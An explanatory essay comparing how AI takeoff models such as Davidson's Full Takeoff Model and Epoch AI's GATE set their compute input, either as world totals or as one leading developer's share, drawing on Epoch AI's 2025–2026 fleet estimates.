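# How AI Takeoff Models Set the Compute Input: World Totals, a Leading Developer's Share, or No Stated Figure

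## What compute a takeoff model needs and how much one developer has

AI takeoff is the rise of artificial intelligence from one level of ability to a much higher one, for instance from systems that can do much of a software engineer's work to systems that outperform every human researcher. A takeoff model quantifies this rise. Some takeoff models are sets of equations that a computer solves step by step, and others are forecasts that give dates and are supported by a spreadsheet. The main result of either kind is usually the takeoff duration, the time between a stated weaker level and a stated stronger one. Modellers choose different levels, so a duration of one year in one model and four in another may not reflect a disagreement.

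Five such models recur in the debate. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE simulate the automation of the economy. AI 2027 is a dated scenario about a fictional leading company, and the AI Futures Model is its successor. The research organisation Forethought has written papers on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms. All five need an assumption about computing power, or compute, but whose compute it covers differs between them. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Using the world total for OpenAI would therefore give it seven to ten times the compute it had.

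### Where compute enters

Training is the most familiar use of compute. A developer runs a large number of chips together for weeks or months, and the size of the run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, they perform. The chip usually used as a reference is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Running 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would take about 6 × 10^26 operations. Larger runs have generally produced more capable AI models, so takeoff models often tie the ability of the best AI system to the largest run anyone can carry out.

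Yet even a developer's largest training run can use a small share of its hardware. Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025, for its Llama 4 Behemoth model, used 32,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Meta's AI laboratory had the equivalent of about 248,000 at the end of 2024. At most laboratories, experiments account for much of the difference. These are smaller runs that test whether a new architecture or training method works before researchers use it in a full run. Experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In a takeoff model, experiment compute can limit the pace of progress even when researchers are plentiful, because they may produce ideas faster than the chips can test them.

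The researchers may be AI systems, which also need chips to run. The number of copies that can run at once is the available compute divided by the compute each copy needs. A report in Epoch AI's collection *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models of the day. A developer with a tenth of that memory could run 3 to 17 million. AI laboratories have already begun to use compute this way. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that coding-agent usage by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026.

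All of these uses share the same chips. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run that researcher's experiments at the same time, and a large training run leaves the developer fewer chips for both.

### Effective compute

Chips are only half of the input. Algorithms improve, and a better algorithm reaches the same performance with fewer operations. Modellers combine the two in a single quantity:

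effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency, or E = C × A.

Efficiency, A, is measured relative to a base year, in which A equals 1. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in the base year and another with 4 × 10^26 FLOP two years later. If its new algorithms need only a fifth of the operations for the same result, A is 5, and effective compute has grown from 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 20. That is a gain of 1.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with 0.6 from chips and 0.7 from algorithms.

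If the same laboratory had an eighth of the chips in that later year, its physical compute would fall to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would need algorithms 40 times as efficient as the base year's to reach the same effective compute. The formula treats eightfold gains in hardware and software as interchangeable, which is a simplification, since some algorithmic gains may appear only in large runs.

In a software-only takeoff, C stays fixed and only A grows. The amount of hardware still matters in such a model, because the fixed stock of chips has to run the experiments and the AI researchers that increase A.

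### Whose compute

A modeller can set C to the world total of AI chips in operation, to one developer's share of that total, or to a normalised amount. To normalise, the modeller sets the starting stock to 1, whatever its actual size, and tracks only the factor by which it grows.

Normalisation sounds evasive, but there is a respectable reason for it. Suppose that the rate of software progress depends on research compute as k × C^a, where a is some exponent and nobody knows the constant k. The modeller picks the k that reproduces the rate of progress observed today, g₀, with today's compute, C₀. The equation then becomes

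rate of progress = g₀ × (C / C₀)^a,

and only the ratio of future to present compute is left in it. One million chips and sixteen million give the same answer as long as both stocks grow at the same pace. Two things keep the owner of the chips from vanishing altogether. Growth rates differ between one company and the world. And g₀ is somebody's rate of progress: if it describes the whole industry's algorithms, then the whole industry's research compute produced it, and a modeller who applies it to one laboratory has assumed that the laboratory could have done as well alone.

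The world total is the natural input for a question about automating the economy, because the number of tasks that AI can take over depends on the chips available everywhere. When a hospital hands its accounts to an AI system, the same human task disappears whether Amazon or Oracle owns the chips. Every company that invests in data centres adds to the total.

One laboratory's research feedback loop runs on the compute that laboratory controls. Its AI systems improve its algorithms, and the better algorithms yield better AI systems, which then improve the algorithms further. OpenAI can't test its ideas on chips that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is using, and it can use copies of an unreleased model as researchers only on hardware it controls. Anyone who models this loop with the world total assumes either that one laboratory controls every chip or that all laboratories share every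 result as soon as they have it.

The assumption of sharing has some merit, because researchers change employers and laboratories copy one another. Over several years, progress in algorithms probably draws on everyone's experiments, so for a slow takeoff the combined research compute of all laboratories may be a better input than any single laboratory's. If the takeoff lasts only a few months and the leader keeps its methods secret, the combined figure is far too high.

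### How much one developer has

Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

OpenAI's fleet is the best known because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. How much compute that supports depends on the type of chip. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts including its server and networking, so 1.9 gigawatts could power 1.3 million H100s. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet made up only of GB200s would equal 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI had a mixture, which Epoch infers from Nvidia's sales, and the central estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of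 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million. Because the two methods rest on different disclosures, their agreement is the best reason to trust the figure.

The estimate of the world's working stock depends on how long chips take to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were not yet fully installed. If installation takes one quarter, the working stock at the end of December equals everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million. If it takes two quarters, the working stock is about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 10.6% of the larger figure and 14.2% of the smaller, which is how Epoch AI gets its range of 10% to 15%. With no delay, the share would be 8.5%.

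A longer delay therefore raises OpenAI's share, because it lowers the total but barely changes OpenAI's own figure, which comes from power capacity already in service. OpenAI's figure falls slightly because a longer delay means fewer of the newest chips in its fleet. The evidence on the delay is thin. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first revenue, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year, which favours the lower share. On the other hand, Nvidia may record a sale when its chips reach a server assembler, before any cloud company receives them, which would make the delay longer. Including the uncertainty in OpenAI's own fleet, the share could be anywhere from about 8% to 18%.

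On the same basis, Epoch's May article estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together have 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably have less than half. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five. The shares in the table are the medians of these estimates divided by each of the two possible world stocks. xAI became SpaceXAI after SpaceX acquired it.

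| Developer, end of 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% | 5.1% |

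The five medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. The 51% mixes two installation delays, so it doesn't quite contradict "less than half". The 12 million is based on a delay of two quarters, but Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's and Meta's figures from chips that their parent companies bought, less a typical delay of about one quarter. The two-quarter delay should apply to Google and Meta as well. With the lowest fractions of working chips in Epoch AI's ranges, 55% at Google and 62% at Meta, the five come to roughly 47% of 12 million.

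For DeepMind, the single-firm input also depends on whether "firm" means the laboratory or all of Google. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of all those sold, and had perhaps 3.4 million of them running. Epoch assigns 46% of the running total to DeepMind (the range is about a third to two thirds) and the rest to cloud customers and Google's other products. The input for all of Google is therefore more than twice the input for DeepMind. The right choice depends on whether Google's management would give DeepMind the rest of its compute if a takeoff began.

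Renting also makes it harder to say how much compute a developer has. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count. Much of a developer's compute also serves customers. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the other half to run its products. That left around 900,000 H100-equivalents for research, or 6% to 7.5% of the world's working stock. A model of the research loop should start from this smaller number, unless the modeller expects the company to turn customers away.

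### How fast the share is growing

For a model with a normalised input, the relevant evidence is how fast compute grew. OpenAI's compute rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million a year after that, which is about fourfold a year and 17-fold over the two years. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. The five developers' combined compute also grew about fourfold in 2025, from about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. That starting total is the sum of their medians, and the 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are little better than informed guesses.

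Figures from later in 2026 suggest that the gap has persisted. Epoch's Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. The newest evidence on the two leading developers covers their spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by Josh You, puts annual growth at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, and Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute. Hardware gets about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending should understate the growth in compute, but rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026.

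Chip counts can understate growth in the number of AI researchers a developer can run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its compute, measured by 8-bit speed, grew 2.6-fold. A takeoff model that estimates its AI workforce from a count of H100-equivalents will miss much of that growth.

A developer can also gain share by renting existing chips from another developer. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal moved that compute from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's.

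Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's total only for a limited time. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock each year while the world's triples. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. AI 2027 also has its leading company's share rising. In Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a podcast interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel goes further, arguing that the two companies earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else for it. Once the leading developers have absorbed the spare chips, their compute can grow no faster than the world's. Epoch estimates that to sustain fourfold annual growth from that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in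 2027.

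## The Full Takeoff Model: fractions of the world's computing power

The Full Takeoff Model is a simulation of the world economy in which AI gradually takes over human work, including the work of improving AI. Tom Davidson designed it, researchers at Epoch AI wrote the code, and the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published the results. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson asks how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.

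Both levels describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Davidson says AI can "readily automate" a task if companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. At the 20% level, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks.

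The framework is "compute-centric" because it assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI even with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's best guess for that amount is 10^36 FLOP, compared with 10^32 FLOP for AI that can perform 20% of tasks. Takeoff then lasts about as long as the world's largest training run takes to grow 10,000-fold (four orders of magnitude) in effective compute. Davidson calls this factor the effective FLOP gap. It is very uncertain, and anything from one to eight orders of magnitude seems plausible to him.

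### From the world's chips to one training run

Two equations in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* determine how much physical compute the largest run gets:

global FLOP next year = global FLOP this year + (world output × fraction of output spent on FLOP × FLOP per dollar)

FLOP for the largest training run = global FLOP × fraction of global FLOP used on that run

Global FLOP is the number of operations the world's chips could perform in a year if they never stopped. The terms in brackets give the capacity of the chips the world buys that year. In Davidson's equation, chips never wear out.

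Davidson gives 2 × 10^28 as one estimate of global FLOP in 2022. The largest training run he knew of, for Google's PaLM model, used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or one ten-thousandth of that total. He takes the world's stock to be twice a year's production, so another year of production at the same rate would raise global FLOP to 3 × 10^28. The largest run would then grow to 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the fraction stayed the same, or to 9 × 10^24 if it tripled.

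In the Full Takeoff Model, the world buys chips and someone trains an AI model on a fraction of them. At a fraction of 10%, a single training run uses a tenth of the world's compute for a year. Neither equation includes individual companies, so the result is the same whether a company, a consortium or a government does the training.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the mathematics, has the same structure. The model's three core production functions cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each turns capital, labour and effective compute into output, given the share of tasks that AI has automated. The output determines how much capital, compute and automation the world has in the next time step. The model has one largest training run, one level of software efficiency and no rival developers.

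A world total suits goods and services and is also reasonable for hardware research, because chipmakers sell a better chip to every developer. But who owns the compute matters for software research and the largest training run.

### Which chips are in the total

Davidson got the estimates of global FLOP from Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, who spent about ten hours on them. The estimates depend heavily on which chips are counted. Discrete GPUs, which are separate graphics processors also used for AI, could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Adding the graphics processors built into laptops and other devices doubles the total to 4 × 10^28, and adding the ordinary processors in phones and similar devices brings it to 2 × 10^29. Lohn had estimated a year's production, which Davidson doubled to get the stock. Davidson warns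 in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the results could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The model doesn't distinguish compute used for AI from other compute, which Davidson calls a weakness. The total for all computing power includes phones, which nobody is going to use to train a frontier model. A tenth of that total could be as much as every discrete GPU in the world. The total can also understate the growth of AI compute, because chip factories can switch from other products to AI chips without making more chips overall. These problems have a limited effect in practice, since Davidson uses discrete GPUs for the model's median case.

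The distinction probably matters less now, because AI chips are clearly no longer a small part of the world's computing power. Epoch AI counts 16 million H100-equivalents of working AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025. Together they could perform about 10^30 8-bit operations in a year, five times Lohn's broadest total for 2022. The comparison is loose, because chips perform 8-bit operations faster than more precise ones.

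### The ceiling of 10%

Davidson assumes that the largest training run can use at most about 10% of global FLOP. The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a run that takes 30% of the world's compute for four months, which is 10% of a year's total. He finds this "somewhat aggressive" but expects strong economic incentives to combine chips for very large runs.

To carry out such a run, a company would need two to three times the share of world compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and it would have to stop everything else. The real requirement is higher, because Lohn calculates the totals as if every chip worked at full speed all year, while the PaLM figure counts the operations a real run performed. At 40% of peak speed, 30% of the world's chips would perform only 4% of the year's global FLOP in four months. Reaching 10% in that time would take three quarters of the world's chips.

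A training run at the ceiling would also cost more than any company in 2023 could afford. In the model, spending on compute can rise to a tenth of world output. At that level, one such run would cost 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion at the time of the report. Davidson notes that the simulation usually reaches AGI before training runs get that expensive.

The gap between the largest run and the ceiling at the start of takeoff matters because raising the fraction increases training compute without requiring new chips. In 2022 the ceiling was between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP, depending on which chips one counts, so the largest run could have grown by three to four orders of magnitude.

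Davidson expects much of this room to disappear before takeoff. He roughly estimates that by 2030, spending on the largest run will have grown about 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion, while additional purchases will have grown the world's stock only about fivefold. The largest run's share of the stock will then have grown about 80-fold, or nearly two orders of magnitude, leaving room for another one to two orders of magnitude. If takeoff begins before 2030, more room will remain, which he puts at one to three orders of magnitude.

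The choice of chips alone changes the ceiling by a factor of ten. Counting phones, rather than only discrete GPUs, lets the largest training run grow another tenfold, even though the added hardware would be of little use for training.

### How fast the fraction rises

In the model, investment in AI speeds up when companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. Davidson's best guess is that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, well before takeoff begins at 20%. From then on, the number of chips in the world doubles about every three years. He based this rate on the chip manufacturer TSMC's growth, how long a chip factory takes to build, and the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War. The fraction of those chips that the largest run uses grows much faster, until it reaches the ceiling.

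It is hard to say how much faster, because Davidson gives conflicting rates. One passage of the *Takeoff speeds report* says the fraction grows tenfold every two years, at a rate of about 110%, but the report's summary tables list 75%. The published summary says the fraction grows "by ~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)". These rates compound continuously, so 110% triples the fraction in a year, while 72% only doubles it.

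The simplified calculation in the summary appears to use the lower rate, because the effective compute of its largest run initially grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Adding 22% for more chips, 75% for the rising fraction, about 25% for cheaper computation and 31% for better algorithms gives 153%, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. With 110% for the fraction, the result would be above 0.8 orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in the fraction takes about two years at the higher rate and three at the lower.

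Neither rate has much evidence behind it. Davidson estimates that from 2012 to 2018 the fraction of AI chips in the largest run grew tenfold every 18 months. He expects slower growth because it is hard to make very large numbers of chips work together, and he calls the result a "wild guess". He can imagine growth as fast as a hundredfold in one year or as slow as tenfold in four years.

Once the fraction reaches the ceiling, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, and growth in effective compute falls from 0.7 to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and the fraction can grow tenfold, the fraction reaches the ceiling in three years, during which effective compute grows by about two orders of magnitude. The other two take five more years, so crossing the gap takes eight years, without accounting for AI that speeds up research.

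If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, the rising fraction of the world's compute used in the largest training run could close most of it. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes how one big actor might make a deal with TSMC or Nvidia to buy most of the company's output for a year and use it for a training run 100 times as large as any before.

In this deal, one developer gets the compute, and the amount is close to the ceiling. Davidson sets the world's stock of chips at two years' production, so more than half of one year's output would be more than a quarter of all the chips in the world, if a single company made them all. He therefore did consider that one developer might acquire the compute that the model gives to the largest run. But the deal is only an illustration. The simulation doesn't include buyers bidding against each other, and the largest run's fraction rises at the same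 rate whether or not anyone could afford it.

In the same passage, Davidson concludes that a sure way to prevent such a sudden takeoff is to make training runs larger early, while AI is still weak, so that little room remains to scale them up once it becomes capable. He doesn't recommend this, because larger runs today could also bring AGI forward by many years.

### One research effort for the whole world

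World compute enters the model a second time through software research. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified equation for the amount of research done in a year:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI systems doing software research, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI performs. As f rises from 0 to 1, research input goes from depending only on L to depending only on C. If effective compute is growing at 100% a year and AI performs a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 25 percentage points to the growth of research input, which is the most Davidson expects hiring to add.

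L stands for all the researchers in the world. The model starts with 1.6 million of them in 2022, which is 0.02% of the world's population, because Davidson estimated that software research received 0.02% of world output. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that this number is 10 to 100 times too high, since these researchers earn far more than the average person, which would put the actual number between 16,000 and 160,000. He argues that the error hardly matters, because the headcount is mainly used to work out whether there are enough chips to replace the researchers, and there nearly always are.

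The Full Takeoff Model sets its compute input, C, as a fraction of the world's computing power. In the full report, the fraction used to run AI systems that do software research rises rapidly to about 10% after investors recognize AI's potential. In the summary, Davidson caps it at about 20%. Even 10% is roughly the share OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025, including the chips that served its customers.

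The model adds all this research into one cumulative total, which determines a single worldwide level of algorithmic efficiency. The largest training run benefits from it immediately, as if all laboratories shared their results.

Davidson was at least consistent, because he also estimated the returns to research from a whole field. For the input, he used Tamay Besiroglu's count of researchers publishing on computer vision, adjusted for pay, which grew at about 20% a year. For the output, he used OpenAI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance at recognising images had halved every 16 months, which is a 52% growth rate in efficiency. Dividing the output growth by the input growth gives 2.5, so each doubling of cumulative research would double efficiency 2.5 times. Davidson cut this to 1.25 because progress on a popular benchmark probably overstates progress towards AGI.

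The estimate therefore uses papers from the whole field to explain the field's progress, so a modeller who replaced C with one company's compute would have to adjust the estimate too.

Davidson uses an input closer to a single firm's compute when he explains why software would improve so fast after AGI. In this example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, a developer trains AGI over four months with 10^32 FLOP of effective compute, then uses a tenth of the same hardware to run AI researchers. That is enough for 100 million of them, and the efficiency of AI software doubles in about a month. Even if the training run had used 30% of the world's chips, a tenth of those chips would be only 3% of world compute, well below the 10% or 20% in the simulation.

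Tasks in the model are poor substitutes for each other, which is one of two features that determine how much a smaller pool of compute would slow research. The simulation uses a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which the tasks AI can't yet do limit total output. If AI automates a fraction x of tasks and only matches the humans it replaces, Davidson's formula gives a rise in output by a factor of 1/(1−x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI labour, his best guess is that output rises by a factor of 1/(1−x)^3.

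When AI has automated half of all tasks, the two factors are 2 and 8. However much compute the world puts into AI researchers, research can't go more than four times faster than it would with just enough AI to do the automated half. A developer with a tenth of the compute would lose some of that fourfold gain but wouldn't be ten times slower. The limit weakens as AI takes over more tasks, and at 75% automation the factors are 4 and 64.

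The other feature is experiment compute. Davidson reserves a fixed share of software research tasks for physical compute, to represent the experiments that no number of researchers can replace. This compute also comes from the world total, and better algorithms don't increase it. A laboratory that has to run experiments on its own chips would reach this limit much sooner than the model's pooled laboratories.

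### How long takeoff lasts

The durations Davidson reports range from a few months to several decades. The table shows the scenarios in the *Takeoff speeds report*, with all figures in years. Davidson ran each scenario again without AI's contribution to research and economic growth, to see how much of the speed came from that contribution.

| Scenario | From 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | The same, without the effects of AI automation | From 20% to 100% of AI research and development tasks |
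|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 18.0 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 32.3 |

In the medium case, which uses best-guess values, the training requirement is 10^36 FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude. "Aggressive" values make takeoff faster, and "conservative" values make it slower.

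The best-known result, a takeoff of about three years, comes from a separate exercise in which Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth longer than 12.5 years. For tasks in hardware and software research alone, the median was 4.3 years.

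The median is shorter than the best-guess scenario's five years for two reasons. Davidson discarded draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which removed many of the large gaps and lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The random draws also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI is already speeding up its own progress when takeoff begins.

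The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a different median, 3.6 years. With a lower training requirement, centred on 10^31 FLOP, Davidson gets 1.7 years. His personal estimate, which allows for delays and sudden advances that the model leaves out, has a median of 3 years and a much wider range, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

Fast takeoffs, unlike typical ones, require somebody to gather a large share of the world's chips quickly. According to Davidson, takeoffs of less than a year happen mostly when the gap is small and there is plenty of room to raise the fraction of chips in the largest run. In the table, the aggressive scenario takes only 0.9 years even without any help from AI, so most of its speed must come from people spending more on training.

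In the median takeoff described in Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, better algorithms contribute about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, higher spending 0.3 and cheaper compute 0.2. At the combined rate of 1.3 a year, closing a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude takes just under three years. Well over half of that speed comes from software research, so the assumption that all laboratories work together may affect the three-year median more than the ceiling on the training run does. The recalculation for a single firm has to treat the assumption and the ceiling separately.

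The slides also list limits on budgets and on the number of AI chips in the world as factors that could slow the growth of spending. A developer that can get only its own share of the chips would reach its limit earlier.

### What the review criticised

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* praised the work as close to the best possible with this kind of analysis, but rated several problems as severe. None of these was the pooling of rival developers, so Davidson did not reply on that subject.

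The reviewer mainly criticized the evidence for the size of the gap. Davidson had drawn on how quickly AI improved within single domains, such as the game of Go. The reviewer thought this was weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy, so the true gap could be larger and takeoff slower. The reviewer also asked for validation, for instance by starting the model in 2012 and comparing its predictions with what happened over the next ten years.

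Two of the reviewer's other criticisms affect whose compute the model should use, although the reviewer made them for different reasons. Davidson multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm increases everyone's effective compute by the same factor. The reviewer argued that better algorithms help more at larger scale, and cited Droppo and Elibol's comparison of two kinds of neural network, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. In their data, the compute an LSTM needed to match a transformer grew as the transformer's compute to the power of 1.18. If that pattern holds in general, a developer with a tenth of the leading developer's compute would have a fifteenth of its effective compute after such an advance.

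The reviewer also wanted Davidson to switch on an option that lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson estimates that this would make AGI arrive about five years earlier in the best-guess case, because the world would have far more compute for running AI than it needed. In the model, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time somebody trained the first one. The option would give the world total another role, since the extra thinking would run on chips owned by many companies.

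Davidson comes closer to the question of ownership in his list of limitations. He says the model doesn't represent the incentives of the actors who invest in training runs and research, and he calls the assumptions it uses instead "hacky". Elsewhere in the *Takeoff speeds report* he warns that a faster takeoff would probably leave fewer important developers and make it easier for one of them to gain a decisive advantage. But the number of developers isn't a variable in the model, so if all but one dropped out halfway through a simulated takeoff, the simulation would still use the whole world's researchers and chips.

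It might seem that one of the existing parameters could account for rivalry. The parallelisation exponent, λ, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once, and competitors who keep secrets certainly duplicate one another's work. Lowering λ achieves less than one would hope, because Davidson estimates the returns to research, r, from past data. When research input grows at a steady rate, the model has

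growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input = λ × r.

Historical data fix the left-hand side of the equation. If a modeller halves λ to allow for duplicated work, r has to double to fit the same data, and the forecast for steady growth doesn't change. The only difference is that progress takes longer to catch up when research input begins to grow faster. The historical data already reflect duplicated work, but a single company cut off from the rest of the field would be something new.

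## GATE: compute bought by the world economy as a whole

Davidson had to assume how fast spending on compute would rise once investors recognised AI's value, but GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates it. The model works out how much of its income the world would invest in AI if the aim were to make people as well off as possible over the long run. This investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. AI can then do more of the economy's tasks, so output rises, and part of the extra output goes back into chips and research.

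*GATE* (2025) measures AI progress by the share of economically useful tasks that AI can perform, from 10% at the start of 2025 to 100% at full automation. The tasks include physical work, which Davidson left out.

### How investment becomes compute

In each simulated year, world output goes to consumption, chips and data centres, research on hardware, research on algorithms, or ordinary capital such as factories. The compute stock, Q, is the number of FLOP the world's AI hardware can perform in a year, and it changes according to

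annual change in Q = (H × I_q) − (δ × Q).

H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and I_q is the spending on hardware at list price. The share of the stock that fails or becomes obsolete each year, δ, is 30%. The actual bill, I_Q, is higher than I_q, because chip factories take around two years to build and rushing the supply chain is expensive:

I_Q = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(a × H × I_q / Q + 1)^χ − 1].

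With the default values (χ = 4 and a = 2 years), adding chips at 10% of the stock per year costs about a third more than list price, and adding them at 100% per year costs ten times list price.

A single developer doesn't face costs like these, because it can double its fleet at close to the market price by buying chips that other companies would have used. *GATE* likewise distinguishes small purchases, which cost roughly the same per chip, from global expansion, which gets steeply more expensive. The formula therefore makes sense only if Q is the world's stock.

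Effective compute, C, is Q multiplied by software efficiency, S, which starts at 1. (A cap for waste heat lowers usable compute, but only at levels far beyond today's.) Better algorithms improve every chip in the world at once, while better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards. Research spending drives both. For software, the equation is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ,

where R is annual spending on software research and θ is a constant that matches today's rate of progress. The exponent φ makes ideas harder to find as S rises, and Λ shrinks to zero as S approaches a ceiling of 10,000 times its starting level. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by only about 10%.

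### One continuous training run

The world can use its effective compute to train AI or to run it:

D + C_I ≤ C

annual change in C_T = D.

D is the effective compute that goes into training during the year, and C_I is the compute that runs AI systems on all their tasks. C_T is the size of the largest training run. GATE has only one run, so C_T is a running total of all the compute the simulated world has put into training. Training gets a fraction of the world total, which the model sets anew each year. Davidson capped the largest run at about 10% of the world's compute, but GATE has no such cap.

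C_T determines which tasks AI can do. By default, full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP of training, but letting AI think for longer can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, so a run of 10^34 FLOP is enough. The share of tasks AI can do starts at 10%, begins to rise when the run reaches about 10^28 FLOP, and then grows by roughly 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase.

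Epoch AI concedes in the model's documentation that the assumption of a single training run is "clearly false", but argues that it makes little difference for two reasons. Training compute grows exponentially, so the newest additions make up most of the total, and a few runs at large laboratories already account for most of the world's training compute. The first argument justifies treating successive runs as one. The second is weaker, because the compute is still divided among several runs. If four rival laboratories each trained a model on a quarter of the compute, the largest run would be 0.6 orders of magnitude smaller, and the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do would be about 9 percentage points lower.

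In GATE, the compute needed to run one "digital worker", an AI that matches one human on a task, ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. If a model is trained with a tenth of the compute a task calls for, each digital worker on that task needs a hundred times as much compute to run.

Tasks are poor substitutes for one another in GATE, as in Davidson's model. Suppose AI automates half of them and supplies unlimited workers for that half. Before any increase in other capital, output roughly triples if people can move freely to the remaining tasks, but only doubles if they can't move at all.

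### A planner in place of firms

In GATE, a "social planner" makes every decision about investment and compute. Economists use this term for a hypothetical, benevolent decision-maker who controls the whole economy. GATE's planner maximises the discounted value of an average household's consumption and, by default, knows in advance exactly how automation will unfold. The model contains no firms, market shares, wages or interest rates. Epoch AI says it wanted to avoid arbitrary choices about market structure, and suggests that the results may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive. It also lists the absence of competing laboratories as a significant limitation, since a powerful company might hold back a new system or rush it out.

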